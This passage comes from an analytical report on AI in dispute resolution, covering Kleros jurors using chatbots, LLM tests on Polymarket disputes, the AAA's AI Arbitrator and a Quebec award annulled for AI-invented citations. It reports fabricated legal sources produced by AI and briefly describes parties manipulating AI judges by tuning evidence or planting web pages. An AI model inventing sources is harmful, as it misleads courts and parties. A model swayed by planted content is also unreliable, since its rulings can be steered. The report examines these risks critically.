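A winner still needs a court to reach money that the smart contract doesn't hold, such as money in the loser's bank account. According to Hochgürtel, Kleros claims that its process fits the framework of legally binding arbitration. The 2021 paper more cautiously described the legal status of Kleros decisions as a subject of research.

Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* describes the best-known precedent, a Mexican case from May 2021 in which a court enforced an award based on a Kleros vote. A human arbitrator issued the award and incorporated the jurors' decision into it without much scrutiny, so the case doesn't establish that a Kleros vote is an award in its own right.

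A jury's vote on its own would face several problems under the New York Convention. The treaty covers awards made in the territory of a particular state, and a jury scattered across the internet has no obvious location. The loser could also object that he never had a proper chance to present his case to jurors he couldn't identify. Adding a human arbitrator deals with the formal problems but protects the loser only if the arbitrator checks the jurors' work. Wolters Kluwer favours requiring the arbitrator to verify that the procedure was fair and the result consistent.

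Hochgürtel thinks a Kleros vote shouldn't count as an arbitration award, even if such votes are usually correct. An arbitrator has to look for the best-justified answer and give reasons for it, whereas a Kleros juror earns money by predicting how the majority will vote. Sharma rightly replies that arbitrators have financial motives too, such as pleasing a party who might appoint them again. But arbitration law treats such motives as a threat to impartiality, while Kleros pays its jurors for agreeing with each other.

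Hochgürtel's point about reasons is harder to answer. A seller who loses by two votes to one may not learn why. Kleros courts can require jurors to justify their votes, but Lesaege and colleagues concede that it is hard for software to distinguish a sensible justification from a random string of characters.

In August 2025 Argentina's consumer protection authority issued Resolution 893/2025, which lets private bodies act as consumer ombudsmen for companies that sign up. As Kleros describes it, the government must first accept the body, and a ruling becomes binding only if the consumer accepts it. Kleros says this gives the ruling legal force comparable to that of a court decision, which is an exaggeration, since a court's judgment binds the consumer whether she accepts it or not. The Argentine rule is better for her because she can turn down a bad ruling, which the buyer in a Kleros escrow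 cannot do.

### When jurors ask a language model

Kleros has always had to worry about jurors who vote without reading the evidence. Lesaege and colleagues work out what such a juror earns on average, compared with a careful one, if all the others are careful:

- Careful juror: (*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D* − *e*
- Lazy juror: (*f* + *D*)(*t*/*p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*

Here *f* is the fee per juror, *D* the deposit at risk, *M* the number of jurors and *e* the value of the time it takes to read the file. The careful juror picks the winning side with probability *p* and the lazy one with probability *t*.

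With the $15 fee, the $20 deposit and three jurors, a careful juror earns an average of $14.97 per case, minus the value of her time, if careful jurors pick the winner 90% of the time. A juror who flips a coin loses about 58 cents per case, as the designers intended. But if buyers win 60% of the cases in that court, a juror who always votes for the buyer makes $3.31 per case without studying the evidence. Kleros could remove that profit by raising the deposit to about $30.

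If a language model picks the winning side as often as a careful human does, then *t* equals *p*, and the lazy juror who uses it earns the full $14.97 for a minute's work. Raising the deposit no longer helps, because it affects both jurors equally. It is uncertain whether current models can predict Kleros juries that well, and when Kleros staff tried several on 99 Lemon disputes, the choice of model changed who won. Still, jurors have an obvious temptation to use one, especially if they already treat voting as a source of yield.

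The Schelling point may also shift to a chatbot's answer. Once a juror suspects that the other two are asking the same popular chatbot, her safest vote is its answer, even if she has tested the checkout page herself and watched it crash. A seller could test his evidence on the same chatbot before filing it, and rewrite it until the answer favoured him.

Appeals also become less reliable when jurors rely on the same AI model. Schuh uses a standard formula for the accuracy of a jury whose members make independent mistakes. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time, a panel of seven 87% and a panel of fifteen 95%. Schuh warns that shared sources of error shrink a panel's effective size, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel does. If fifteen jurors all copy the same answer from the same model, the effective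 size is one, and the buyer has paid $225 for an appeal that repeats the first panel's mistake.

The parties would probably never know. Kleros records an address and a vote, and neither shows whether a person read the file. A register of verified humans wouldn't help, because it proves only that a person owns the address, not how she reached her decision. Kyriakides and colleagues recommend Kleros to courts partly because it keeps human judgment at the centre of an automated process, but whether it does now depends on what jurors do in private.

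Kleros itself has started to experiment openly with AI jurors. According to its 2026 update, it launched an Automated Curation Court in 2025, with rules and fees adapted to AI agents, and ran test cases to see how different AI tools responded to the incentives. It also had language models judge past and current cases and compared their decisions with the human jurors', but the update doesn't include how often they agreed.

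Kleros is also researching a new defence against lazy voting, which would adjust how much a juror risks based on how difficult the other jurors' evaluations suggest the case is. That might catch someone who votes at random. But jurors who use the same AI model would agree with each other, which could make a hard case look easy. The one juror who had tested the checkout page could then face the larger penalty.

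## Polymarket and UMA: token-holder votes compared with the rulings of language models

UMA settles disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket. Kleros draws a few jurors by lot for each dispute, but anyone who has staked UMA's token can vote on any UMA dispute, and votes backed by more tokens count for more. Researchers have also given Polymarket's disputes to language models, so the models' rulings can be compared with the token holders' votes on the same cases.

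### From a $750 bond to a vote

Polymarket's users bet by trading shares. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 9 cents suggests that traders see a chance of about 9%. A smart contract holds the money, but it can't determine on its own whether the event happened. It needs an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to programs on a blockchain. Polymarket has mostly used UMA.

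Settlement begins when someone proposes an answer and deposits a bond, which was $750 in a case described by Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. The answer stands unless a challenger also posts a bond, within two hours according to Fortune (2024). Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that challengers dispute only about 1.5% of UMA's proposals. Anyone could once propose an answer, but UMA restricted this to approved parties after the disputes of 2025, as The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes.

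A vote takes 48 to 96 hours. As in Kleros, voters commit to hidden votes, reveal them later and lose part of their stake if they are in the minority. They can answer Yes, No, too early to tell, or an even split.

Someone who owns 30% of the tokens staked in a Kleros court may not get a seat on the jury. A holder with the same share in UMA votes with all his tokens in every dispute, and their share of the vote grows when other holders don't vote. That rarely gives him a majority, but it can be enough to block the required consensus. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a dispute in which "too early" received 34.8% of the vote from fewer than 6% of the voters. Yes had 65.2%, still short of the required consensus, so voters got another 24 hours to argue or change their minds. Kleros also lets a loser appeal to a larger panel, whereas UMA's vote is meant to be final.

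### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

One of Polymarket's best-known disputes was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who had made a point of wearing military dress even on formal occasions, had worn a suit. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the market would pay Yes if he was photographed or filmed in one between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June he came to a NATO event in a dark jacket and trousers. Protos thought they seemed to be made of the same cloth but were cut less traditionally than a classic suit. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, report that opponents objected to the lack of a tie or a matching set. The rule didn't define a suit precisely enough to settle the dispute.

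The question went to three votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports 92.74% for "no suit yet" in the first vote and 93.76% in the second. In the third vote, held after the deadline, 93.25% voted No and 5.44% Yes. The market closed on 8 July with a trading volume of $242 million.

Losing bettors blamed UMA's largest holders. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that all UMA tokens were worth only $95 million, and that the ten biggest voters held about 30% of the tokens cast in an average vote. Comparing that $95 million with the market's $242 million in trading volume overstates the temptation to manipulate the vote, because volume counts a share again each time it changes hands. Even if the ten biggest voters cast 30% of the final vote, all of it for No, No still won about 90% of the remaining votes.

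The landslide doesn't quite clear the large holders, because a small holder who thought the outfit was a suit but expected the large holders to vote No would expect to lose money by voting Yes. The result therefore reflects what voters expected of each other as much as what they thought of the jacket. Traders seem to have expected a No vote too, since Yes never rose above 20 cents in the final stretch.

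Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied that anyone had manipulated the result. The main argument on UMA's side, also recorded in Polymarket Guide's *Community Reaction*, is that dishonest votes would lower the token's price. Kleros makes the same argument about PNK. How much protection this gives depends on whether a holder would lose more on his tokens than he would gain from the bet. A holder with $5 million in tokens who expects a bad ruling to cut their price by 5% would lose $250,000, and would still profit if the ruling earned him more than that on the bet.

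### The Ukraine minerals market

A smaller dispute three months earlier had gone worse for UMA. Traders had put $7 million into a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. There was no official agreement, but the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and the market resolved to Yes. Shares bought at 9 cents paid out $1 each.

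A crypto security researcher quoted by Cointelegraph called this a governance attack. He claimed one holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the vote, through three accounts. If so, the other 15 million tokens still made up most of the vote. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* attributes just over 1.3 million tokens to the suspected attacker, a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, and says nobody appeared to have made much money. An attacker would normally have bet heavily on Yes first.

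EDA News reports a more mundane explanation from a user of the social network X. This is weak evidence, but it fits how the voting works. According to the user, Polymarket announced that it was too early to settle the market only after voters had committed their hidden votes. They could no longer switch, so the big holders revealed their Yes votes to avoid a penalty. If so, a rule meant to keep voters honest helped prevent them from correcting a wrong answer.

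Malwa reports that Polymarket conceded the market had resolved too soon, but said that this was not a "market failure" and refused refunds. It promised clearer rules. People who had bet on No lost their money even though they were right about the facts and Polymarket had acknowledged it.

### Voters who also bet

Nobody proved in either dispute that voters had ruled in favour of their own bets, but a Wall Street Journal analysis from May 2026, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that voters often had the opportunity. At least 60% of the active UMA voters over the previous year had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half the votes.

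UMA has no rule against voting on one's own bet, and most of its voters are anonymous. One voter, known as Scout, admitted to the Journal that he routinely voted on his own bets. He argued that voters with no money at stake spend at most five minutes on a case, which would be a serious problem but does little to justify his own conflict of interest.

A spokesman for UMA's foundation said that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost. He may be right about many of the complaints. The Journal counted votes by people with a stake, but not how many results those votes changed. In one case, the vote went 87% to 13% against a Canadian who had bet $567 against a ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, a margin that a single voter with a stake could hardly have caused. A better test would remove the votes of people with a stake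 from all 300 disputes and count how many results change.

Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote. But by the time of the Journal's article, traders had disputed more than 1,150 bets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. In June, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) described a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the settlement process is open to manipulation.

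A bettor can argue with token holders on the chat service Discord before they vote, and can see their wallets and votes. If he loses, he depends on Polymarket to overrule UMA, which it has rarely done, and its terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes.

### Five models and 259 disputed markets

Wen and his co-authors tested whether language models would reach the same decisions as UMA. In October 2025 they collected about 140,000 events from Polymarket and found 558 that users had disputed, 259 of which had reached a final resolution. They gave each of these 259 to five models with web search and told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. They ran each model three times and took the majority result as its answer.

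| Model | Agreed with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 227 (87.64%) |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 249 (96.14%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 (88.03%) | 248 (95.75%) |
| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 166 (64.09%) |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 185 (71.43%) | 223 (86.10%) |

Only four markets separate the top three models, which is well within the margin of error for a sample of this size, but the gap between them and GPT-4o is real. GPT-4o also changed its answer between runs in more than a third of the markets, so a bettor's payout could have depended on which run was used. Consistent answers weren't necessarily reliable, since the search version of GPT-4o usually gave the same answer across runs but disagreed with UMA more often than any other model.

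The figures measure agreement with UMA, and UMA can be wrong. A model that read the news in March 2025 and concluded that Ukraine had not signed a minerals deal would be counted as wrong. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27 markets, and the paper doesn't examine which had the better case. Those 27 are the most interesting markets in the sample, because they are the ones where replacing the voters with DeepSeek would have moved money from one group of bettors to another.

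Some of the 259 markets may never have reached a vote of the token holders, and the paper doesn't count how many did. In the sequence that the paper calls typical, somebody proposes an answer, somebody disputes it, a second proposal follows and the market resolves. A model that matches an unchallenged second proposal may just have answered after the facts were clear, which is much easier than ruling on the suit.

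The results also lack a baseline. Wen and colleagues write that even the weaker models beat chance by a wide margin, but they don't give the split between Yes and No. If 80% of the markets had ended in No, a program that always answered No would have beaten GPT-4o. The market price shortly before the decision would be another useful comparison. In the suit market, a program that simply backed the favourite would have matched UMA.

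The models may also have used later information. The researchers asked them to ignore it but did not block it, and a search for Zelenskyy's suit could easily turn up an article about the ruling. The newer models may have seen some results in training, since DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet came out in the second half of 2025, while GPT-4o dates from 2024. Later information can't explain all the differences between models, because the search version of GPT-4o should have benefited from leaked results and did worst. But 89.58% probably overestimates how well the models would have done at the time of the disputes.

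In a second experiment, four models read only the rules of 1,098 markets, half of them disputed, and tried to predict which ones users would dispute. Claude did best, at 57% accuracy, while GPT-4o scored 40%, worse than chance. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mainly from events rather than wording. The suit market suggests that the two are hard to separate, because the word "suit" seemed clear until a president wore something close to one. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a developer's case for automated settlement, still treats ambiguity as a problem for the question's writer rather than the oracle.

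### Three models that vote or debate

Kota's study, a Yale thesis from May 2026, handles the later-information problem better. He took 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market whose own staff settle its bets, and gave three models identical search results, filtered by date. He reports that 59% of the answers were No, so a program that always answered No would score 59%.

The best single model, DeepSeek V3, scored 82.42%. A confidence-weighted vote among all three models raised this to 83.43%, or twelve more correct answers. The vote would have reached about 91% if the models' mistakes had been independent, but they tended to get the same questions wrong. The scores are lower than those of Wen's best models, even though the questions in this test were mostly undisputed. The comparison is rough because the models and search tools differ, but it adds to the suspicion that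 later information helped the models in Wen's study.

Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was only 76.11%, which he attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. His figures don't support this, because the models changed only 88 answers after the exchange, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. One model, which the text calls GPT-5 Nano and the tables GPT-4o, scored 82.34% alone and 74.35% after the debate, but changing its answers lowered its score by only ten questions, less than one percentage point. It must already have been scoring well below 82.34% in the first round, which was supposed to be identical to the independent test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether debate does harm.

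His most practical finding is that agreement among the models can help decide when to call in a human. When all three models agreed and were highly confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they matched Kalshi's staff 97.87% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority matched the staff 57.82% of the time. A platform could let models settle the first group and send the rest to people. That would still leave about twelve wrong answers among the 563 it settled automatically, with nothing to flag them. In one such failure, all three models wrongly said that Glen Powell had not hosted the comedy show Saturday Night Live, because the articles they received didn't mention him.

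### AI in live settlement

UMA already uses language models to propose answers. *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%* (Morgan) describes a bot that does this and leaves disputes to the existing process. The 95% seems to be the bot's accuracy in its best category, since Kota gives that figure for objective events with clear data. For overall accuracy, he gives about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. The bot costs around half a cent per answer and can reply that it is too early to tell. As a further safeguard, it checks its answers against Polymarket's current prices, which makes it partly dependent on the traders whose bets it helps to settle.

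Chainlink, a rival oracle company, explains in *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* that it settles Polymarket's five- and fifteen-minute bets on cryptocurrency prices without a dispute period. Settling them requires a reliable price feed but no language model. Chainlink separately tested a language model on 1,660 past Polymarket outcomes in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*. According to Kota, the model was right 99.7% of the time on sports but 84.3% on politics, and the test included only heavily traded markets, which tend to get plenty of press coverage.

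The venture capital firm a16z crypto wants to go further and let a language model be the judge. Bettors would know the whole mechanism before they bet. The model would also not own UMA tokens or take bribes, which is a real attraction after the Journal's findings. But a bettor could test the question on the model beforehand, as a party to a Kleros dispute could with the jurors' chatbot. A bettor could also publish web pages for the model to find, to influence its ruling, and this may be cheaper than buying tokens.

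Polymarket is rebuilding its contracts to take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, and tentatively plans to switch new markets over on 2 November 2026, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). A language model could in principle become one of those sources. In the arrangement Morgan describes, a bettor who thinks the bot has misread the news can still post a bond and force a human challenge.

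## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator: a model drafts and a human signs

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, has run private arbitrations in the United States since 1926. On 3 November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator, in which a language model drafts the award and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. A person therefore examines every case, whereas people examine the answers UMA's bot proposes only if somebody pays to object. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes the service as the first AI arbitrator from a major arbitral institution. The launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limits it to construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses.

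The association insists that the human arbitrator always decides. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision".

### A leaking roof, step by step

Suppose a contractor replaces a warehouse roof and bills the company that owns the building for the last $40,000. The company won't pay because the roof leaks. The contractor blames the leak on an old skylight he wasn't hired to work on.

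Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February 2026, the contractor files his claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the administration and the human arbitrator's pay. The owner has ten business days to agree to the process. If the owner refuses, the contractor gets his fee back, and the case moves to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for the association's arbitration. The original version, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), started the timetable once the owner answered or missed the deadline, so it was unclear whether an owner who never replied had consented. The timetable now starts only after the owner agrees.

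The contractor then has ten business days to send his arguments and evidence, the owner has ten to respond, and the contractor has ten more to reply. If the owner also claims for water damage, it pays another $2,500 and gets a final reply of its own. The model and the arbitrator use only what is in these submissions, so an email the contractor attached to his first filing doesn't count unless he includes it again.

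Next, the model summarises the case. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who ran the association when it launched the service, explains this step in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. Several AI agents break each claim into the points a party has to prove, match the evidence to each point, and ask the parties whether the result is right. The contractor might answer that the summary leaves out his email warning the owner about the skylight. McCormack says she underestimated how much this step would matter. She argues that people accept bad news more easily when they feel heard.

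Software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. She must disclose any conflict of interest, and if either party objects to her for bias or lack of diligence, the association replaces her. This is more generous than the Model Law, under which a challenge can fail. But the system that picks her also writes the draft she will check, and the rules don't explain how it chooses. It may simply take the next available name, though the parties can't confirm this.

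In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner (2026) describes what the arbitrator does next. She reads the summaries and the parties' corrections and clicks through screens where she approves or edits each key issue, such as whether the contract covered the skylight. The model analyses each issue, and she can comment on its analysis. The model then drafts an award with reasons, which she can approve, edit or rewrite. Her signed award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, except in unusual circumstances.

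According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's main web page for the service, the parties never see the model's analysis of the issues or its draft award. They can correct its account of their submissions, but not the reasoning based on it.

### Where the savings figures come from

The American Arbitration Association advertises that cases finish 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less with its AI arbitrator. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published on 13 October 2025, attributes these figures to "early testing". The service opened three weeks later, so the figures can't come from real cases. The main web page now attributes the same figures to "early results" and also gives a cost saving of 35 to 45%. All of these figures are best read as the association's own projections.

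The association has given a second set of figures that doesn't match the first. Feiner reports that a human arbitrator typically needs 60 to 75 days for such a case and that the association expects 30 to 45 days with the AI, a saving of 40 to 50%. A saving of 20 to 25% would mean roughly 45 to 60 days.

Neither range fits easily with the deadlines in the rules. If the contractor and the owner use all the time they have, the owner's answer, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or 63 calendar days. Feedback adds more time, and each party can also ask for an extra week at each submission stage. A case can finish in 30 to 45 days only if the parties file early or the association starts counting later. Parties who file early would save time with an ordinary arbitrator too.

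The cost figure is even harder to check. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes it as a comparison with traditional documents-only construction cases, but it isn't clear whether the figure includes the parties' lawyers' fees. The $2,500 fee is reasonable for a $40,000 claim, but it would be two and a half times the sum in dispute for the $1,000 website.

### Built from old awards

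*AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (American Arbitration Association, 2025), the association's first announcement, describes a system trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with expert-labelled examples. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback on each stage. Law360 (2025) puts the collection at about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents, and points out that few other kinds of dispute have a comparable set. This could make it hard to extend the service to them.

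The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. In McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*, McCormack says the consultants left once a first version was working and the association had enough staff to continue alone. According to Feiner, the system runs on OpenAI's models and refers to handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they evaluate a case. "Trained" could therefore mean that the association adjusted a model with the old awards, wrote instructions based on them, or both, and the announcements don't specify which.

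A committee at the association oversees ethics, compliance and the model's outputs. This is sensible, but the association sells the service, so its committee can't replace an outside evaluation.

No outside evaluation has appeared, and the association has not published how many cases the service has decided or how often arbitrators change the draft. The only public count comes from The Verge, which reported in February 2026 that the AI Arbitrator had one case on its docket, three months after the association began offering it. The association handles more than half a million cases a year. In *International Arbitration* (2026), the law firm Akin Gump promised another briefing once there was more reliable data on how users rate the awards.

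In September 2026, the association published a survey on trust. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (American Arbitration Association, 2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Experience may create trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The survey measures what professionals think of AI, not whether it drafts correct awards.

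### What the model may have learned from past awards

In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), lawyer Omer Er objects that the old awards contain the biases of the arbitrators who wrote them. He also worries that the model will neglect arguments that rarely or never came up in those cases.

Suppose past arbitrators usually ruled against contractors who relied on a phone call instead of a signed change order. A model that learned from their awards would probably do the same. That might be right in most cases but wrong for the roofer, if he and the owner had agreed to every earlier change by phone. This tendency would affect every case the model handled, whereas in a human arbitrator it would affect only her own cases.

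Akin Gump reports that the association says it has detected and corrected biases, but gives no method or results. One test would be to run the same case file several times, changing only the companies' names and sizes, and count how often the draft awards the money to a different side.

McCormack answers such worries by saying that humans make many mistakes too. She told The Verge that appeal courts overturn a considerable number of rulings, and that DNA evidence suggests an error in 3 to 5% of criminal convictions. She is right that the AI should be judged against human arbitrators rather than against perfection. But errors in criminal trials reveal little about how often arbitrators misjudge contract disputes, and there are no results for the AI to compare with human error rates.

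### How closely the arbitrator checks the draft

The most important objection for the losing party is that the arbitrator may simply approve what the model wrote. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticizes the association for giving no firm guidance on how closely she must review the submissions. The rules require her to be diligent and allow her to rewrite the whole award, but they don't expressly require her to read the evidence herself.

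She also has good reasons to be quick. Her pay comes out of a fixed fee of $2,500, and even if she received all of it, it would cover little more than six hours at $400 an hour. The association tells its arbitrators that the system will increase the speed and volume of cases and so give them more work.

Feiner explains that in an ordinary case the arbitrator may have to work through hundreds of pages before she can start, while the AI gives her organized summaries. If she reads all the pages anyway, much of the promised saving probably disappears. If she doesn't, she may never learn that the model missed an email, unless a party noticed the omission at the feedback stage.

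The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece from May 2026, answers this objection. It concedes that some people expect a rubber stamp, but prefers "not to be cynical" and predicts that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of the first ten cases, but the prediction is much less convincing for the five-hundredth.

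Evidence from the courts, however, shows that a judge's signature doesn't guarantee a careful review. According to Feiner, at least two US federal judges had to apologise in 2025 after issuing orders with made-up facts that came from generative AI. These judges weren't paid per case, so they had no fee-related reason to rush, and an invented fact is easier to catch than many mistakes because a reviewer only has to look it up. A misreading of three months of emails about a skylight would be harder to spot. Two incidents are too few to show how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

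The association shows the parties the model's summaries, a safeguard that a judge working alone with a chatbot lacks. If the model invents a fact in a summary, the contractor or the owner will probably notice, since both were there. But the parties see nothing the model writes after that, so only the arbitrator can catch a fact it invents in its analysis of the issues or in the draft award.

The association has also told Feiner that human arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the AI's judgment as with each other's. It offers this as reassurance, but the claim also suggests a way to test whether arbitrators review the drafts independently. Suppose two arbitrators who read the same files separately would pick different winners in 15 of 100 cases. If the association is right, an arbitrator working only from the files would also disagree with the model in about 15. Arbitrators who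 start from the model's draft should reverse the result about as often if their review is independent. If they reverse it only twice, the draft has probably swayed them in the other 13 cases. Good arguments in the draft might explain some of those 13, but a gap that large would suggest that the review isn't very independent. The association could run this check by having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts.

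A more direct experiment would give two groups of arbitrators the same files. One group would also get drafts that deliberately overlook the contractor's email. If that group ruled against the contractor much more often, the drafts would be misleading the people who are supposed to correct them. The association has published no such test, so nobody outside it can say how often its arbitrators catch bad drafts.

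### What the loser can find out

Suppose the arbitrator signs an award against the contractor, and its reasons don't mention his email. He has ten business days to ask her to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. She can't reconsider the decision itself, even if she now sees she was wrong.

If the contractor suspects that the arbitrator signed the draft without reading his evidence, he can't check by comparing the draft with the award, because he has no right to see the draft. He can ask for copies of the case documents, but the association decides which of them are confidential. By using the rules, he has also agreed not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify, and not to hold them liable. A Quebec court has annulled an award over the use of AI, but the contractor would have trouble collecting the evidence for a similar challenge.

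Arbitrators rarely have to explain how they spent their time, and one who works without a model can skim the file too. But she has to write the award herself, so if she hasn't understood the dispute, her reasons are likely to show it. When a model drafts the award, the reasons can be fluent whether or not the arbitrator has read anything. The contractor therefore loses one of the few ways he had to judge her work.

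Law360 expects that disputes over these awards will focus on disclosure, fair procedure and whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment, and that courts will be more comfortable if there is a clear record of human oversight. The system could easily log which documents the arbitrator opened and what she changed, and give the log to both parties with the award, but the rules don't provide for this.

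The parties can protect themselves somewhat by agreeing at the start that the award will be advisory. But a contractor waiting for $40,000 has little reason to pay $2,500 for advice that the owner can ignore.

### The Resolution Simulator

In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator but needs only one party. That party submits both sides' arguments and gets a simulated, non-binding decision (American Arbitration Association, *Resolution Simulator*). The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the association hopes the simulator will make people less sceptical of the AI Arbitrator.

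The simulator could show the roofer that his case is weak before he spends $2,500, but it could also help him win a case he ought to lose. Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, advises parties to organise their submissions so that AI can read them easily, and to use the simulator for a trial run. A contractor could test several versions of the skylight story and file the one that does best. The owner can rehearse too, so the advantage goes to whoever has more time and money for it.

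After a ruling, the simulator might help the losing contractor judge how much the arbitrator changed the model's draft, which the rules don't let him find out. If he enters both sides' actual submissions and the simulated decision matches the signed award almost word for word, he has some reason to think the arbitrator changed little. This would be more evidence than he can get from the association's own procedure, but it would be weak, since the association may have updated the model in the meantime and the arbitrator may simply have agreed with the draft.

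### Plans for 2026 and a private rival

The American Arbitration Association promised in September 2025 to extend the AI Arbitrator to other industries, other types of dispute and larger claims during 2026. In May 2026 Lerner still expected an extension later that year, to types of dispute the association had not named. The association's *AI Arbitration Explained* lists only two-party construction cases decided on documents and describes the expansion as planned. With larger claims, the parties would have more reason to pay for a thorough human review and could lose more without one.

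The project has lost its most prominent advocate, McCormack. Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years* reports that she was to step down on 2 October 2026, with an interim head taking over. She is moving to the legal technology company Clio to run its business with courts, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

Private firms have made bolder promises. In an interview with LawNext (2025), two founders of Arbitrus presented it as an AI judge that would decide cases within 72 hours and cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000. The $100,000 average can't come from small documents-only cases like the roofer's, for which the association charges $2,500 per claim, so the two services' prices are hard to compare.

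The founders also reported no hallucinations, meaning invented facts or sources, in 100 test cases. This is a good result, but the founders are selling the product, and the sample is small. A system that invented something in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of inventing nothing in 100. The test also measures only one kind of error. An award against the roofer could cite only real documents and still be wrong about who was responsible for the skylight.

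## The Quebec award annulled for its use of AI, and the law on handing over a decision

The roofing contractor would struggle to show that his arbitrator had left the reasoning to AI. Two claimants in Quebec were able to show this because the award against them relied on legal sources that didn't exist. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled that award on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

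### A late claim for empty beds

Centre de Santé Osman houses and cares for adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal that is now part of Santé Québec. Osman signed two agreements with the authority in 2019, but its first resident arrived much later. Osman claimed C$1,225,000 for the period when its beds were available but empty.

The health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents care providers like Osman, had negotiated a national agreement that covered pay and disputes. A provider that disagreed with the authority had 90 days to send a written notice, and only the written consent of the authority and ARIHQ could extend the deadline. The authority gave Osman its final refusal on 3 November 2021, but ARIHQ did not send the notice until 1 August 2024.

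The parties picked an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten names. The authority asked him to dismiss the claim because it was brought after a 90-day limit. Osman and ARIHQ replied that the limit was invalid, because Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. Jeanniot heard both sides for half a day in July 2025. On 8 August he dismissed the claim without deciding whether the authority owed Osman anything.

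### The five sources

Jeanniot's own legal reasoning cited five sources. One was an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand that nobody could find. Three were court decisions whose plausible reference numbers belonged to other decisions on unrelated subjects. The last was an arbitral award involving the hospital CHU Ste-Justine, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that no such award existed. The nearest match was a real labour case with a similar number, which Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* counts as a sixth source. That case concerned a 30-day limit set by statute, but Jeanniot had cited the award for a 30-day limit set by contract.

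The award's other case law appeared only in Jeanniot's summary of the parties' arguments, so his own analysis relied on no genuine legal source.

Osman and ARIHQ applied for annulment in early November, just inside the three-month limit. They proved their case by looking up the references. Santé Québec objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI or that the sources were false. Sheehan answered that a civil court only needs to find a fact more likely than not, and that the references plainly led to something other than what was cited. He inferred the use of AI from the false sources alone.

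### Why a legal mistake stands and a delegated decision doesn't

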